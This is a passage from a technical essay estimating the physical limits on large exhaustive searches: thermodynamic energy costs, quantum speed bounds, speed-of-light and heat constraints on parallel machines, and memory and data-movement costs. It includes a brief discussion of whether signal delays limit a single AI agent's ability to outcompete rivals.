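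Konopik and colleagues estimate from the Xeon Phi data that a is about 10^-20 joule-seconds. At this value, the extra energy exceeds the Landauer limit at a few operations per second. If a single serial device had to process all 10^27 bits of the example search in 12 days, the formula would give 10 joules per bit and 10^28 joules in total, about as much as the Sun emits in half a minute. No device could work that fast, and the formula would fail at much lower speeds. A trillion devices running at a billion operations per second each would draw about 10 gigawatts during the search. Using a thousand times as many devices, each a thousand times slower, would reduce this to 10 megawatts and finish the search in the same time.

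This extrapolates from one chip at one clock speed. Transistors leak current even when they aren't switching, so below some speed, slowing a real chip down no longer saves energy. The constant a also isn't fixed by nature at its present value. The lowest measured value that Konopik and colleagues know of, from an experiment with molecular magnets at about 1 kelvin, is a billion times smaller. They suggest Planck's constant as the quantum minimum, which would be more than 10,000 times smaller still, but no one has proposed a system that would reach it.

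Even a small share of serial operations reduces the energy advantage of parallel machines. If 1% of the operations have to run one after another, the extra energy per operation in a very large problem is only about 10,000 times lower than on a fully serial machine. The exhaustive search is close to the ideal parallel case because its longest chain of dependent operations has only about a hundred steps.

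Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2023), in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, consider the Landauer limit nearly useless for analysing real computers. A machine can reach the limit only if its designers can use any physical process, but real designs have constraints, and almost every constraint increases the energy used.

Building a computer from separate parts can increase the energy needed to erase its memory. If two bits always have the same value, together they hold only one bit of information, so erasing both should require k_B T ln 2. But if a separate circuit erases each bit without regard to the other, the total is twice that. Bennett's method avoids this kind of waste. The scratch memory used to test a candidate depends entirely on the candidate, so it contains no further information once the candidate is known. Running the test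 backwards uses this dependence to clear the memory without erasing each bit separately.

A circuit also dissipates extra energy when the statistics of its data differ from those it was designed for. A bit that is 0 nine times out of ten has only 47% of the entropy of a fair coin toss, so the minimum energy needed to erase it is 47% of k_B T ln 2. A circuit designed for evenly balanced bits still dissipates the full k_B T ln 2. Wolpert and colleagues point out that a clocked processor can't avoid such mismatches, because it repeats the same physical process at every tick while the statistics of its data change. In an exhaustive search, nearly every test returns "no", so almost all the energy used to erase the results at k_B T ln 2 per bit is wasted.

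They also qualify the case for reversible computing. A single run may in principle dissipate no energy, but a full cycle, in which a new input replaces the old one, always dissipates some. A search that generates its own candidates by counting would incur this energy loss once per problem rather than once per node.

Noise raises the minimum energy further. In a conventional chip, an energy barrier keeps each bit in place, and the chance that thermal motion carries the bit over the barrier falls roughly as e^(-E/k_B T), where E is the barrier's height. Limiting expected errors to one in 10^27 operations requires a barrier of about 62 k_B T, or 90 times the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues similarly allow one to two orders of magnitude for reliability. A conventional transistor turns most of this energy into heat each time it switches, so the minimum for the search rises from 0.8 to about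 70 kilowatt-hours. This is still well below what any current chip would need.

### How fast energy can compute

Besides the Landauer limit on the energy a computer gives off as heat, there is a separate limit on the energy it must contain while it runs, even if it loses none. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that a quantum system with average energy E takes at least h/(4E) to change into a state that a measurement can distinguish with certainty from its starting state. Here h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, and E is measured from the system's lowest possible energy.

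The proof starts with a quantum state written as a combination of energy levels E_n with weights p_n that add up to 1. After a time t, the state's overlap with the original is the sum of p_n e^(-2πi E_n t/h), and the two states are fully distinguishable only when this sum is zero. For any x ≥ 0, cos x is at least 1 - (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this inequality to each term shows that the real part of the overlap is at least 1 - 4Et/h plus 2/π times the imaginary part. When the overlap is zero, both parts are zero, so 4Et/h must be at least 1.

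A system that alternates between two states can reach this speed, but one that passes through a long series of different states, as a computer usually does, needs a time of at least h/2E for each change of state. Adding a joule to a computer can therefore raise its speed by at most 3 × 10^33 operations per second. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't change the maximum total speed, since each processor slows down in proportion to its smaller share.

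Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962. His limit is E/h, or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram if all the mass counts as energy. Lloyd notes that critics said his derivation misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time. The later theorem gave a limit of the same order a sounder derivation.

### A one-kilogram computer

Lloyd applies these limits to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By E = mc^2, its energy is 9 × 10^16 joules. If each operation takes the minimum time of h/4E, the computer could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, or half as many under the stricter limit for long series of states. Schmidhuber used a limit of the same order per kilogram to estimate how many programs a machine with the mass of the sun could try.

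At 1,000 operations per node, the search of 10^24 nodes would occupy the whole computer for about 2 × 10^-24 seconds. Light takes about a third of a nanosecond to cross the machine, so in practice the delay between its parts would determine how long the search took. In a year, the computer could examine about 10^55 nodes, enough for an exhaustive search 55 steps deep with ten options at each step.

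The memory of Lloyd's one-litre computer depends on its entropy, because the number of bits a system can store is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states it can be in. Lloyd estimates the maximum by treating the litre as full of thermal radiation with the same total energy as the computer. This gives 2 × 10^31 bits at a temperature of nearly 600 million kelvin. He compares this state to a thermonuclear explosion and doubts that anyone could control it.

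The physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a more general ceiling on storage. A region of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a sphere of one litre, the limit is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits, far above Lloyd's estimate. Only a black hole reaches the bound, and a kilogram would have to shrink to a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres to become one. It would then hold only 4 × 10^16 bits and last for about 10^-19 seconds. Whether such an object could compute at all depends on unsettled questions about quantum gravity.

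Errors are a more immediate difficulty, because correcting them means erasing the faulty bits, which produces heat that has to leave through the machine's surface. Lloyd calculates that the machine would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in 10^10 operations. Even at that rate, it would need 4 × 10^26 watts of power, slightly more than the Sun's total output.

His estimate for ordinary matter is less extreme. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored a bit and took part in 10^15 operations per second, the computer would perform 10^40 per second. A tenth of a kilogram could hold a one-bit result for each of the 10^24 nodes. In a year, the computer would search to a depth of 44.

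### Can a computer be fast with little energy?

These speeds all assume that each operation takes the computer to a new, distinguishable state. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) shows that this isn't necessary. It describes a quantum computer with a counter that tracks how many operations the machine has completed. The counter starts in a superposition of many values, spread over a range about as long as the program itself. This superposition moves along the counter as a broad wave and carries the computation with it. Because the wave is so wide, moving it by one step hardly changes the state of the machine, and a program of any length passes through only about three fully distinguishable states.

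Jordan adds idle steps before and after the program so that no part of the wave starts partway through it. In one example, the idle section at each end is twice as long as the program, and a measurement finds the finished result at least 88% of the time. The ratio of speed to energy grows in proportion to the length of the program, so it has no upper limit.

The design is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the time between distinguishable states, but it shows that a maximum computing speed doesn't follow from the theorem alone. The figure of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second is therefore an estimate that rests on an extra assumption, not a proven ceiling. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) reports Jordan's conclusion that energy alone doesn't determine the speed of a computer. Other papers keep the older reading. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025)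 still derives a maximum number of operations from energy and time, and adds that quantum computers reach it if the energy counted is that of the interactions that carry out the operations.

Jordan doubts that physics allows unlimited speed. If the forces between the machine's parts have a fixed strength, his design runs at a constant speed with less and less energy. To run ever faster at constant energy, it needs forces that grow with the length of the program. Nobody has shown whether a different design could avoid this, or whether such a machine could withstand noise.

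The distance between a computer's parts also limits its speed, because signals can't travel faster than light. If neighbouring parts are 0.2 nanometres apart, a typical distance between atoms, light takes about 7 × 10^-19 seconds to pass between them, so they can't exchange more than about 10^18 signals per second. This is well above the 10^15 operations per second in Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter. Jordan's result also doesn't change the Landauer limit, because the result concerns the energy a computer contains, not the heat it releases when it erases a bit.

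### How much room is left

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a research note for Forethought by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), estimates how far chips are from the Landauer limit. Chips at the time could perform about 10^13 arithmetic operations per joule. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it erases at least 8. Allowing for some intermediate steps, the note assumes 10 erased bits per operation, which puts the ceiling at 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips could therefore improve by about 6.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of three million, before reaching it. Davidson et al. call the note rough and add that reversible computing could go further.

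Ho and colleagues address the narrower question of how efficient conventional chips can become. They estimate how little energy a transistor can use per switch, how many transistors an operation needs, and how much energy goes into charging the wires between them. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule for 4-bit numbers, uncertain by about a factor of five either way. They assume the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits, which gives 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule for 16-bit numbers, about 207 times the H100's figure.

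For 8-bit numbers, Forethought's ceiling is about 25,000 times higher than the one for conventional chips. Three assumptions explain the difference. In the middle of the ranges Ho and colleagues use, a transistor needs about 60 times the Landauer limit to switch reliably, and an 8-bit operation switches about 1,200 transistors, where Forethought counts 10 erased bits. Charging the wires multiplies the total energy by about four. Forethought's ceiling is what physics permits if engineers abandon nearly everything about present chips except irreversible logic, and the lower ceiling is a better guide to what current technology can reach.

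The efficiency of AI chips doubled about every 2.7 years in the 15 years before the paper by Ho and colleagues. At that pace, a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years, and an improvement of 6.5 orders of magnitude would take about 58 years.

More recently, Takahashi and Hayashi measured how much compression a language model gains per joule of additional training energy. They compared two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The larger model could compress a billion tokens of text into 4.5 × 10^8 fewer bits, and they estimate that its training took 4.4 × 10^9 more joules. The gain is about 0.1 bits per joule, compared with 3.5 × 10^20 at the Landauer limit. Doubling the length of the test text would double this figure without any change to the models, so it is useful for comparing training runs but not for measuring the distance to a physical limit.

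For exhaustive search, even the larger of these margins adds little depth. With ten options at each step and the same energy, a 207-fold improvement in efficiency adds 2.3 levels, and reaching Forethought's ceiling adds 6.5. According to the note, solar power on Earth and a larger share of electricity could also raise the energy available to AI chips by a factor of 300,000, and capturing the whole output of the Sun could raise it by another factor of a billion. Combined with efficiency at the ceiling, this extra energy would take the search about 21 levels deeper.

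## Signal speed, distance and the removal of heat

A machine with unlimited energy would still need time to combine its results. Adding processors makes the machine larger, so signals have further to travel, and no signal can exceed the speed of light, about 30 centimetres per nanosecond. Beyond some size, extra processors are too far away to help. Fisher (1988), in *Your favorite parallel algorithms might not be as fast as you think*, worked out how this limits the speed of a parallel machine.

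### Fisher's bound

Suppose a search has to deliver its answer at one place after a time t. A processor can affect the answer only if its signal arrives in time, so the processor must lie within a distance ct, where c is the speed of the signals. In three dimensions, the volume within that distance grows as t^3, and so does the number of processors it can hold if each needs some minimum amount of space. Each processor has time for at most a number of steps proportional to t, so the total work that can affect the answer grows at most as t^4.

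In three dimensions, T steps of work take time at least on the order of T^(1/4), however many processors are available. On a flat chip, the processors that a signal can reach in time t fill a disc, so their number grows as t^2 and the work they can do grows as t^3. The minimum time for T steps therefore grows as T^(1/3). In d dimensions, it grows as T^(1/(d+1)).

Inputs and outputs also take up space, so some of a problem's I inputs must start at a distance of order I^(1/d) from where the answer appears. The same reasoning applies to its K outputs. Fisher's full bound is the largest of I^(1/d), K^(1/d) and T^(1/(d+1)). An exhaustive search starts from one position and returns one plan, so only the work term, T^(1/(d+1)), matters.

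The derivation assumes that signals have a maximum speed and processors a minimum size. Arrighi and Dowek (2023), in *The principle of a finite density of information*, explain why it needs both assumptions. If signals were infinitely fast, infinitely many processors could share a problem from any distance. If processors could shrink without limit, infinitely many could fit into a small space, each half as wide as the one before. The maximum speed is firmly established and its value is known, but the maximum density of information is less settled. Fisher's bound therefore shows how time grows with work, but the actual time depends on how tightly engineers can pack processors.

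### The search at the speed of light

In a search that lasts for time t, a processor at distance r can work for only t − r/c, because its result needs time r/c to arrive. Suppose there is one processor in every cube whose side is the distance light travels in one step. With time measured in steps and distance in cube sides, the total work is the integral of 4πr^2(t − r) from r = 0 to r = t, which is (π/3)t^4. The search of 10^24 nodes therefore takes at least about 990,000 steps.

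If a step takes a nanosecond, each cube is 30 centimetres wide. The search then takes about a millisecond, 10,000 times longer than with a processor for every node and no delay between them. The ball has a radius of 300 kilometres and contains about 4 × 10^18 processors. On a flat sheet with one processor per 30-centimetre square, the search takes at least 10^8 steps, or a tenth of a second. The sheet has more than five times the surface area of the Earth.

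The supply of hardware runs out long before the speed of light limits the search. A billion processors at the same spacing would fit in a ball less than 200 metres in radius. Light crosses that ball in just over a microsecond, while the search takes 12 days. Each tenfold increase in the number of processors would shorten the search about tenfold, up to around 10^18 processors.

The minimum time is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the processor density. Packing a million processors into each cube instead of one therefore reduces it only by a factor of 32, to 31 microseconds. The ball shrinks to a radius of about 9 kilometres but contains 30 times as many processors.

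Even if hardware could grow without limit, search time would still grow exponentially with depth. With ten options at each step, a machine that expands to match the work takes 10^(1/4), or about 1.8, times as long for each extra level. In a year, it could search to a depth of 66 and would reach a radius of one light year. At one gram per processor, a ball that size would collapse into a black hole, so the machine could not keep growing at the same density for that long.

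### Whether a machine can reach the bound

An exhaustive search comes close to the bound because its parts hardly need to communicate. The first 18 choices can identify one of 10^18 processors, which then searches the last six levels, a million nodes, by itself. Each processor only has to receive the starting position and send back its best result. If the starting position has to travel from the centre, the minimum time rises from 1 millisecond to about 1.7 milliseconds.

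Problems whose parts depend on each other can sometimes also be solved in a time proportional to the fourth root of the work. Stout's *Fine-Grained Computation in 3-Space* (2024) studies grids of processors that exchange data only with their immediate neighbours. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the general method takes about n^3 steps. Stout shows how a three-dimensional grid of n^(9/4) processors can do it in a time proportional to n^(3/4), while a flat grid needs a time proportional to n. For n = 100 million, the work is 10^24 steps. Ignoring constant factors, the three-dimensional grid takes 10^6 steps and the flat grid 10^8, the same figures as for the search. Stout cautions that the constants for the three-dimensional methods are impractically large.

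Finding a path through a maze is closer to planning. Suppose a maze has a million squares on each side and a processor in every square. A signal could spread outwards from the start, one square per step, but a winding path can pass through about half of the 10^12 squares, so the signal could take about 5 × 10^11 steps to reach the end. Another method repeatedly divides the maze into quarters, finds the shortest distances between the squares on the edges of each piece, and joins the pieces together. On a flat grid, this finds the shortest path in time proportional to the side of the maze, or about a million steps if we again ignore the constant factor, so a long plan doesn't always take a long time to find.

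The third dimension saves less time in practice than the formula suggests. Markov notes that going from two dimensions to three reduces a minimum time of t to t^(3/4), but only if designers can keep adding layers as the problem grows. In 2014, when he wrote, stacked chips had two or three layers, and their main benefits were better manufacturing yields and faster connections. Ten years later, Stout still calls the third dimension a very weak link in stacked chips.

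### Getting the heat out

Fisher's bound accounts for processors and signals but not heat. In a solid ball, the heat from erasing information has to leave through the surface, which grows only as t^2. If each square metre can pass a fixed amount of heat per second, the total that can escape in time t grows as t^2 × t, or t^3. Irreversible work can therefore grow no faster than t^3, so the minimum time for T steps becomes proportional to T^(1/3).

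This is the same exponent as for a flat sheet. Each processor in a sheet has its own patch of surface for cooling, while one in the middle of a ball has to share the surface with everything around it. Building in three dimensions therefore loses its advantage for very large irreversible computations. Liquid cooling doesn't change this, because the coolant also has to cross the surface, and both its speed and the amount of heat it can hold are limited.

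Suppose each of the 4 × 10^18 processors in the 300-kilometre ball uses one watt, and the machine runs one search after another. Every square metre of its surface would have to give off 3.7 million watts. To radiate that much into space, the surface would have to be at about 2,800 kelvin. At room temperature, it could radiate only about 1/8,000 of the heat, so the machine would have to slow down accordingly.

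A single search is different because the machine can store the heat until it finishes. In one millisecond, each processor releases a thousandth of a joule, which would warm a gram of silicon by about a thousandth of a degree. The processor could run for about 70 seconds before the silicon became 100 degrees hotter. The t^4 law would still eventually fail, because the heat a ball can hold grows with its volume, which is again proportional to t^3. With these figures, heat would start to limit a single search at around 10^43 nodes.

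Reversible computing would recover some of the loss. By the formula from Konopik and colleagues, a device that completes one operation per interval τ would still give off heat at a rate proportional to 1/τ^2. For a ball of such devices whose radius grows as t, the total heat output scales as t^3/τ^2. The surface can only remove heat at a rate proportional to t^2, so τ must grow as √t. The work completed in time t then grows as t^4/√t, or t^3.5, which lies between the other two cases.

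A smaller version of this problem occurs inside each chip. According to Markov, transistors' power use fell more slowly than their size, so a chip could no longer run all its circuits at once without overheating. The part that has to stay switched off is called "dark silicon". He cites projections from some studies that it would reach 99% of the chip. Designers can instead run the circuits more slowly, which trades latency for throughput.

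### Realizable circuits

Complexity theory usually ignores these physical limits. It classes a problem as highly parallel if it is in NC, which means that a polynomial number of processors can solve it in at most some fixed power of log n rounds, where n is the size of the input. A typical example is finding the best of 10^24 results, which takes 80 rounds of pairwise comparison. But the last rounds take much longer than the first because they compare results from distant parts of the machine.

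The preprint *Realizable Circuit Complexity* (Prada and Mali, 2025) defines a class of circuits that takes distance into account. A circuit that runs for time t in d dimensions may have at most about t^d gates, and at most about t^(d−1) bits may cross any section through it at once. Every gate has a fixed size and a limited number of inputs. The class would equal NC if the number of dimensions could grow without limit and the circuit could have any polynomial number of gates, but in real space it is smaller.

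The limit on gates follows from the same assumptions as Fisher's bound. The limit on crossings also follows from finite speed and density, because the bits that cross a surface in one step must come from a thin layer next to it. Arrighi and Dowek use the same argument to show that a wire can carry only limited information per second. Prada and Mali derive both limits from a model in which particles affect only their neighbours and have a minimum spacing, a maximum speed and a maximum entropy density.

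The paper's main conclusion, that parallelism in physical space gives at most a polynomial speedup, is right. It already follows from Fisher's bound, under which any parallel method with T steps of work in d dimensions takes at least about T^(1/(d+1)) time. An exponential search therefore stays exponential on any such parallel machine. But the paper also claims that the degree of the polynomial is at most d − 1, which in three dimensions would mean that a task of T sequential steps takes at least about √T steps in parallel. The search of 10^24 nodes would then need 10^12 steps, a million times Fisher's minimum.

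| Case | Minimum time for work T | Steps for T = 10^24 | Time at 1 ns per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three dimensions, Fisher | T^(1/4) | 10^6 | 1 millisecond |
| Flat sheet, Fisher | T^(1/3) | 10^8 | 0.1 seconds |
| Three dimensions, limited by heat | T^(1/3) | 10^8 | 0.1 seconds |
| Three dimensions, Prada and Mali's claim | T^(1/2) | 10^12 | 17 minutes |

The table leaves out constant factors, which matter most in the heat row, where they depend on the cooling and the energy per step.

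The paper states the claim in the last row as a corollary, without proof. If T is the total number of sequential steps, as the wording suggests, the claim is contradicted by Stout's matrix multiplication, which reduces n^3 steps to n^(3/4) while staying within the limits on speed and density. The exhaustive search also contradicts it, because its processors need almost no communication.

The square root seems to come from a separate result about inputs. Prada and Mali argue that a circuit with n independent input bits needs at least about n^(1/(d−1)) time, compared with n^(1/d) in Fisher's bound. For 10^12 bits in three dimensions, this means a million steps instead of 10,000. Their argument assumes that all the bits must cross the surface at the same moment. If the bits can arrive over the whole running time, the total that gets in grows as t^d, and the paper's appendix uses this to derive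 the weaker bound. Stout's matrices start out spread through the volume, so they don't have to cross the surface. The stricter bound is therefore correct for a machine that must take in its whole input at once, but not for parallel computing in general.

Their circuits also have no feedback, so each gate acts only once. A processor in Fisher's model can work at every step, so the model's total work grows as t^(d+1), while the number of gates grows as t^d. The appendix gives an extension to circuits with feedback, but the main results don't use it.

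The preprint gives two conflicting versions of the heat limit. Under a theorem in the main text, the total number of bits erased by time t can grow no faster than t^(d−1), where d is the number of spatial dimensions. That exponent is right for the number erased per unit of time, because heat escapes through the surface, whose area grows as t^(d−1). A theorem in the appendix adds up the heat that escapes over the whole period and correctly gives t^d for the total, or t^3 in three dimensions. It still assumes a fixed maximum heat flow per unit of surface area, which depends on the material and the cooling method.

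### One large agent or many local ones

The same delays affect a system that has to respond to events. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), a translation of a 2018 Japanese paper, Takahashi argues that these delays limit how much computing power one AI agent can use against its rivals. An agent that combines information from all its parts before deciding can't respond faster than signals can travel between those parts. Takahashi compares this to the human brain, whose response time of about a tenth of a second depends on its size and the speed of its nerve signals. To stay ahead of its rivals, an agent has to predict their actions further ahead than either side's response time. This favours keeping each agent's computing hardware close together.

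An agent could avoid the delay by placing copies of itself near the events in advance, but Takahashi argues that the copies would then have trouble agreeing. According to the CAP theorem, if the connections between copies may fail, a distributed system can't guarantee both that all copies hold the same data and that every copy always answers. Another theorem shows that when messages may take arbitrarily long, the failure of a single process can prevent the others from ever reaching agreement. Takahashi accepts that systems can usually get around both problems by waiting long enough, but waiting slows them down. One agent could therefore find it hard to dominate all the others, which makes a world of many interdependent agents more likely.

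The physical part of this argument is sound, but it matters only at large distances. In optical fibre, a signal takes about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the Earth. An agent spread over the planet could therefore consult all its parts in about a fifth of a second, which is not much slower than a person reacts. The agent would lose to a machine in one building only in contests shorter than that. A billion processors could fit within 200 metres of a central point, so an agent in a single place could be very large before the distance between its parts slowed it by a few microseconds.

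Delay also matters much less when the parts seldom need to communicate. If a billion processors around the world shared the search of 10^24 nodes, the distance between them would add a fifth of a second to a 12-day run. Processors that work for an hour between exchanges would lose less than 0.01% of their time to that delay. If they had to exchange results after every millisecond of work, they would spend over 99% of their time waiting. According to Markov, communication limits don't hold back web search and multimedia processing the way they do many other tasks.

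Fast local responses don't always require agreement either. A central system can take hours to work out a set of rules, then send them to copies around the world that apply them to local events within microseconds. The copies respond as fast as independent agents would, while still pursuing the central system's aims. Takahashi's objection applies when copies have to make a joint decision immediately, for example when two copies on different continents try to spend the last of the money in the same account. Either one waits for the other, or they divide the money beforehand and risk leaving some of it where it isn't needed.

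## Memory capacity and the cost of moving data

An exhaustive search can divide its tree among processors that each return a single result. Many search methods also have to store the nodes they have examined, either to continue from them later or to detect a state already reached by another route. This memory can run out, and moving data in and out of it takes time and energy.

### How much a search has to remember

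Breadth-first search uses each level of the tree to build the next, and A* may return to almost any state it has reached, so both normally store every node. In the tree of 10^24 nodes, a node at depth 24 takes about 80 bits to describe, because each choice among ten options takes 3.3 bits. If we assume 100 bits per node, which leaves some room for a score, the whole tree takes 10^26 bits, or 1.25 × 10^25 bytes.

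Storage installed worldwide in 2021 totaled 7.9 zettabytes (7.9 × 10^21 bytes), according to IDC's *Worldwide Enterprise Global StorageSphere by Vertical Industry Forecast, 2022-2026*. The search would need about 1,600 times that amount, or 160 times the current total if storage had grown tenfold since then. A program that tests each node on creation can avoid storing the last level, but this only cuts the requirement to a tenth. Enterprise storage cost about $0.39 per gigabyte in the second quarter of 2026, up from $0.29 in the first, according to IDC's *Enterprise Storage Systems Market Insights*. At that price, storage for the whole tree would cost nearly $5 quadrillion.

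This is an engineering limit rather than a physical one, since ten kilograms of ordinary matter could store the whole tree by Lloyd's estimate.

Much smaller searches run out of memory too. According to *Heuristic Search for Large Problems with Real Costs* (Hatem, 2011), A* does so in about ten minutes. A processor that handled a node every nanosecond, as in the example, would produce 12.5 gigabytes of nodes per second and fill a 64-gigabyte memory in about five seconds.

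Depth-first search avoids the problem. It follows one branch to the bottom, goes back to the last junction with an untried option and continues from there. It stores only the nodes on its current path, which take 2,400 bits at depth 24. A billion processors searching separate parts of the tree would need 300 gigabytes in total. But the first plan the search finds may be much longer than necessary, and without a depth limit it may follow a single branch forever.

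### Iterative deepening

Iterative deepening finds a shortest plan with about as little memory as depth-first search. It first runs a depth-first search limited to one step. If that search finds no plan, it discards everything and starts again with a limit of two steps, then three, and so on. The first plan it finds must be a shortest one, because the searches with lower limits found nothing.

Starting again adds little work in a tree with many options. With ten options at each step, the search to depth 24 visits about 1.11 × 10^24 nodes, counting every level. The search to depth 23 visits a tenth as many, the one to depth 22 a hundredth, and so on. All 24 searches together visit 1.23 × 10^24 nodes, 11% more than the last search alone. In general, with b options at each step, all the searches together visit b/(b − 1) times as many nodes as the last one, so the repetition adds 3% in chess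 but doubles the work when there are two options at each step.

Iterative deepening does much worse when many paths lead to the same state, because it keeps no record of the states it has visited. On a street grid with four directions at every junction, there are 4^24 (about 2.8 × 10^14) paths of 24 steps, but only 1,201 junctions lie within 24 steps of the start. Breadth-first search with a record of visited junctions examines each junction once, while iterative deepening may follow nearly every path.

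Planning problems often have this structure because independent actions can come in any order. Ten such actions have 3.6 million possible orders, all ending in the same state. In *Compressing Pattern Databases*, Felner, Meshulam and colleagues give the example of the four-peg Towers of Hanoi, where moving one disk from peg A to peg B and another from C to D gives the same position in either order. They describe depth-first methods as hopelessly inefficient for this puzzle, and they used frontier A*, which keeps only the states at the edge of the explored region. On the street grid, the edge at 24 steps has 96 junctions. In a tree with ten options at each step, however, the last level contains nine tenths of all the nodes, so keeping only the edge saves very little memory.

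Iterative deepening can also use a heuristic, as in IDA*, which limits the sum of the steps taken and the estimated steps remaining. Each round raises the limit to the smallest sum that exceeded the previous one. If every action counts as one step, a round usually adds many new states. If actions have fractional values, such as travel times, few states share the same sum, and a round may add only one new state. Examining N states then takes about N^2/2 visits, which is 500 billion for a million states. Hatem proposes running A* on disk for problems with fractional values and many duplicate states.

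### Searching on disk

Disks hold far more than main memory but are slow to reach arbitrary locations. A hard disk takes roughly ten milliseconds each time, so looking up 10^13 states one at a time would take about 3,000 years. Disk-based searches therefore delay checking for duplicates. They write new states to disk as they generate them and later sort the file so that identical states are next to each other. They can then delete the extra copies in one pass through the file.

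In *Large-Scale Parallel Breadth-First Search*, Korf and Schultze (2005) improved such methods and tested them on sliding-tile puzzles, in which the player slides numbered tiles into an empty square. On a 3 × 5 board, their changes cut both time and storage by a factor of 3.5 on two processors. They also completed the first full breadth-first search of the Fifteen Puzzle, which has a 4 × 4 board and over 10^13 states. Storing those states at 100 bits each would take about 130 terabytes.

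Their method included a fast way to convert an arrangement of tiles into a unique whole number. That number can serve as an address in a table, where a single bit records whether the search has reached the state. A table with one bit for every state of the Fifteen Puzzle takes about 1.3 terabytes. Sliding puzzles also have the advantage that every move can be undone. A move from a state at depth k leads to depth k − 1 or k + 1, so the program can delete older levels without missing a duplicate.

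The example search has 10^11 times as many nodes as the Fifteen Puzzle has states, but searching from both ends would reduce it to a size that disks can handle. The program would have to store about 10^12 nodes from one end, or 12.5 terabytes, and look for matches with the nodes from the other. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives rough figures for a flash card that holds 4,096 gigabytes and delivers 4 gigabytes per second in reads of 4,096 bytes. Four cards could hold the stored half. Together they could handle at most about four million reads per second, so looking up 10^12 nodes separately would take about three days. If the program sorted both halves first, it could compare them by reading each once from start to finish, which would take about 13 minutes per half. Sorting would add several more passes, but the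 whole job would still take only hours.

Researchers have only recently begun to combine parallel search, external memory and searching from both ends. In *On Parallel External-Memory Bidirectional Search*, Siag, Shperberg and colleagues (2024) found only one earlier publication that combined all three, and they developed a framework that covers searches from one end or both.

### How much data has to move

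A processor has a small, fast memory on the chip and a larger, slower one outside it. The more often the processor can reuse a number before replacing it, the less data has to move between the two.

Multiplying two matrices of 10,000 rows and columns by the standard method takes 10^12 multiplications. If the processor fetched both numbers for every multiplication, it would move 2 × 10^12 numbers. With enough fast on-chip memory for three million numbers, it can instead work on blocks of 1,000 by 1,000, holding one block from each input matrix and one from the result. It then does 1,000 block multiplications and fetches two million numbers for each, or two billion in total. Quadrupling the fast memory allows blocks of 2,000 by 2,000, which halves the traffic to one billion numbers, because the processor does only 125 block multiplications and fetches eight million numbers for each.

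Multiplying two n × n matrices by the standard method with a fast memory of M words requires moving at least on the order of n^3/√M words in and out of that memory. Hong and Kung proved in 1981 that no order of operations can reduce this by more than a constant factor.

A later proof represents the n^3 multiplications as small cubes that fill a large one, with the entries of the three matrices on its faces. The shadow that a group of multiplications casts on each face covers the entries the group uses. If no shadow covers more than k entries, the group contains at most k^(3/2) multiplications. While the processor moves M words, it can use at most about 2M entries from each matrix, the M already on the chip and the M it moves. It can therefore complete at most about (2M)^(3/2) multiplications before it has to move another M words. Dividing n^3 by this number and multiplying by M gives the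 bound.

Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, so a search with a learned heuristic can reuse much of its data if it evaluates many positions together. Checking for duplicate positions allows much less reuse. Sorting is the usual method, and the memory traffic it needs falls only with the logarithm of the fast memory's size.

The energy needed to move data also depends on how far it travels. *The spatial computer* (Gianinazzi, Ben-Nun and colleagues, 2022) models a flat grid of processors in which the energy of a message is proportional to the distance it covers. Finding the best of n results takes energy proportional to n, because most messages go to near neighbours. Sorting n items takes energy proportional to n^(3/2), because a typical item may have to cross much of a grid that is √n processors wide. For 10^12 items, sorting takes a million times as much energy as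 finding the best one, ignoring constants. An exhaustive search that only has to report its best result can therefore use much less energy to move data than a search that sorts the same number of states to find duplicates.

### The energy of a memory access

In 2014 the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz estimated that multiplying two 32-bit numbers took about 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an older generation of chip. Fetching data from DRAM, the main memory outside the processor, took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules. The table uses rough figures from Ma and Patterson for four current kinds of memory. Its last two columns show capacity and power, each divided by bandwidth. HBM4 is the latest high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked DRAM chips placed next to the processor.

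| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read it all | Picojoules per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 0.03 seconds | 3 |
| Low-power DDR5 module | 16 GB | 51 GB/s | 0.3 seconds | 7 |
| DDR5 module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 1.3 seconds | 29 |
| Flash card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | 17 minutes | 1,600 |

Fetching a 16-bit number takes about 50 picojoules from HBM4 and 470 from DDR5. An H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules for a 16-bit operation, so the fetch takes about 70 times as much energy from HBM4 and 670 times as much from DDR5. These ratios assume that each memory runs at full bandwidth, and scattered reads raise them. A read from DDR5 returns 64 bytes, so fetching one 100-bit node leaves about 80% of the data unused.

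If the example search had enough HBM4 to hold its tree, writing every node once would take about 85 million kilowatt-hours, or 300 megawatts for 12 days. That energy is three times the highest estimate for switching one gate per erased bit. A depth-first search uses almost none of it because its current path fits on the chip.

### Why processors have outgrown their memory

Between 2012 and 2022, the speed of NVIDIA's processors on 64-bit arithmetic grew 80-fold while their memory bandwidth grew 17-fold, according to Ma and Patterson. By 2022, a program therefore had to do almost five times as much arithmetic on each number it fetched to keep the processor busy. The H100 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, but its memory can supply at most about 2 × 10^12 16-bit numbers per second, so a program must do about 500 operations per number fetched to keep the processor from waiting.

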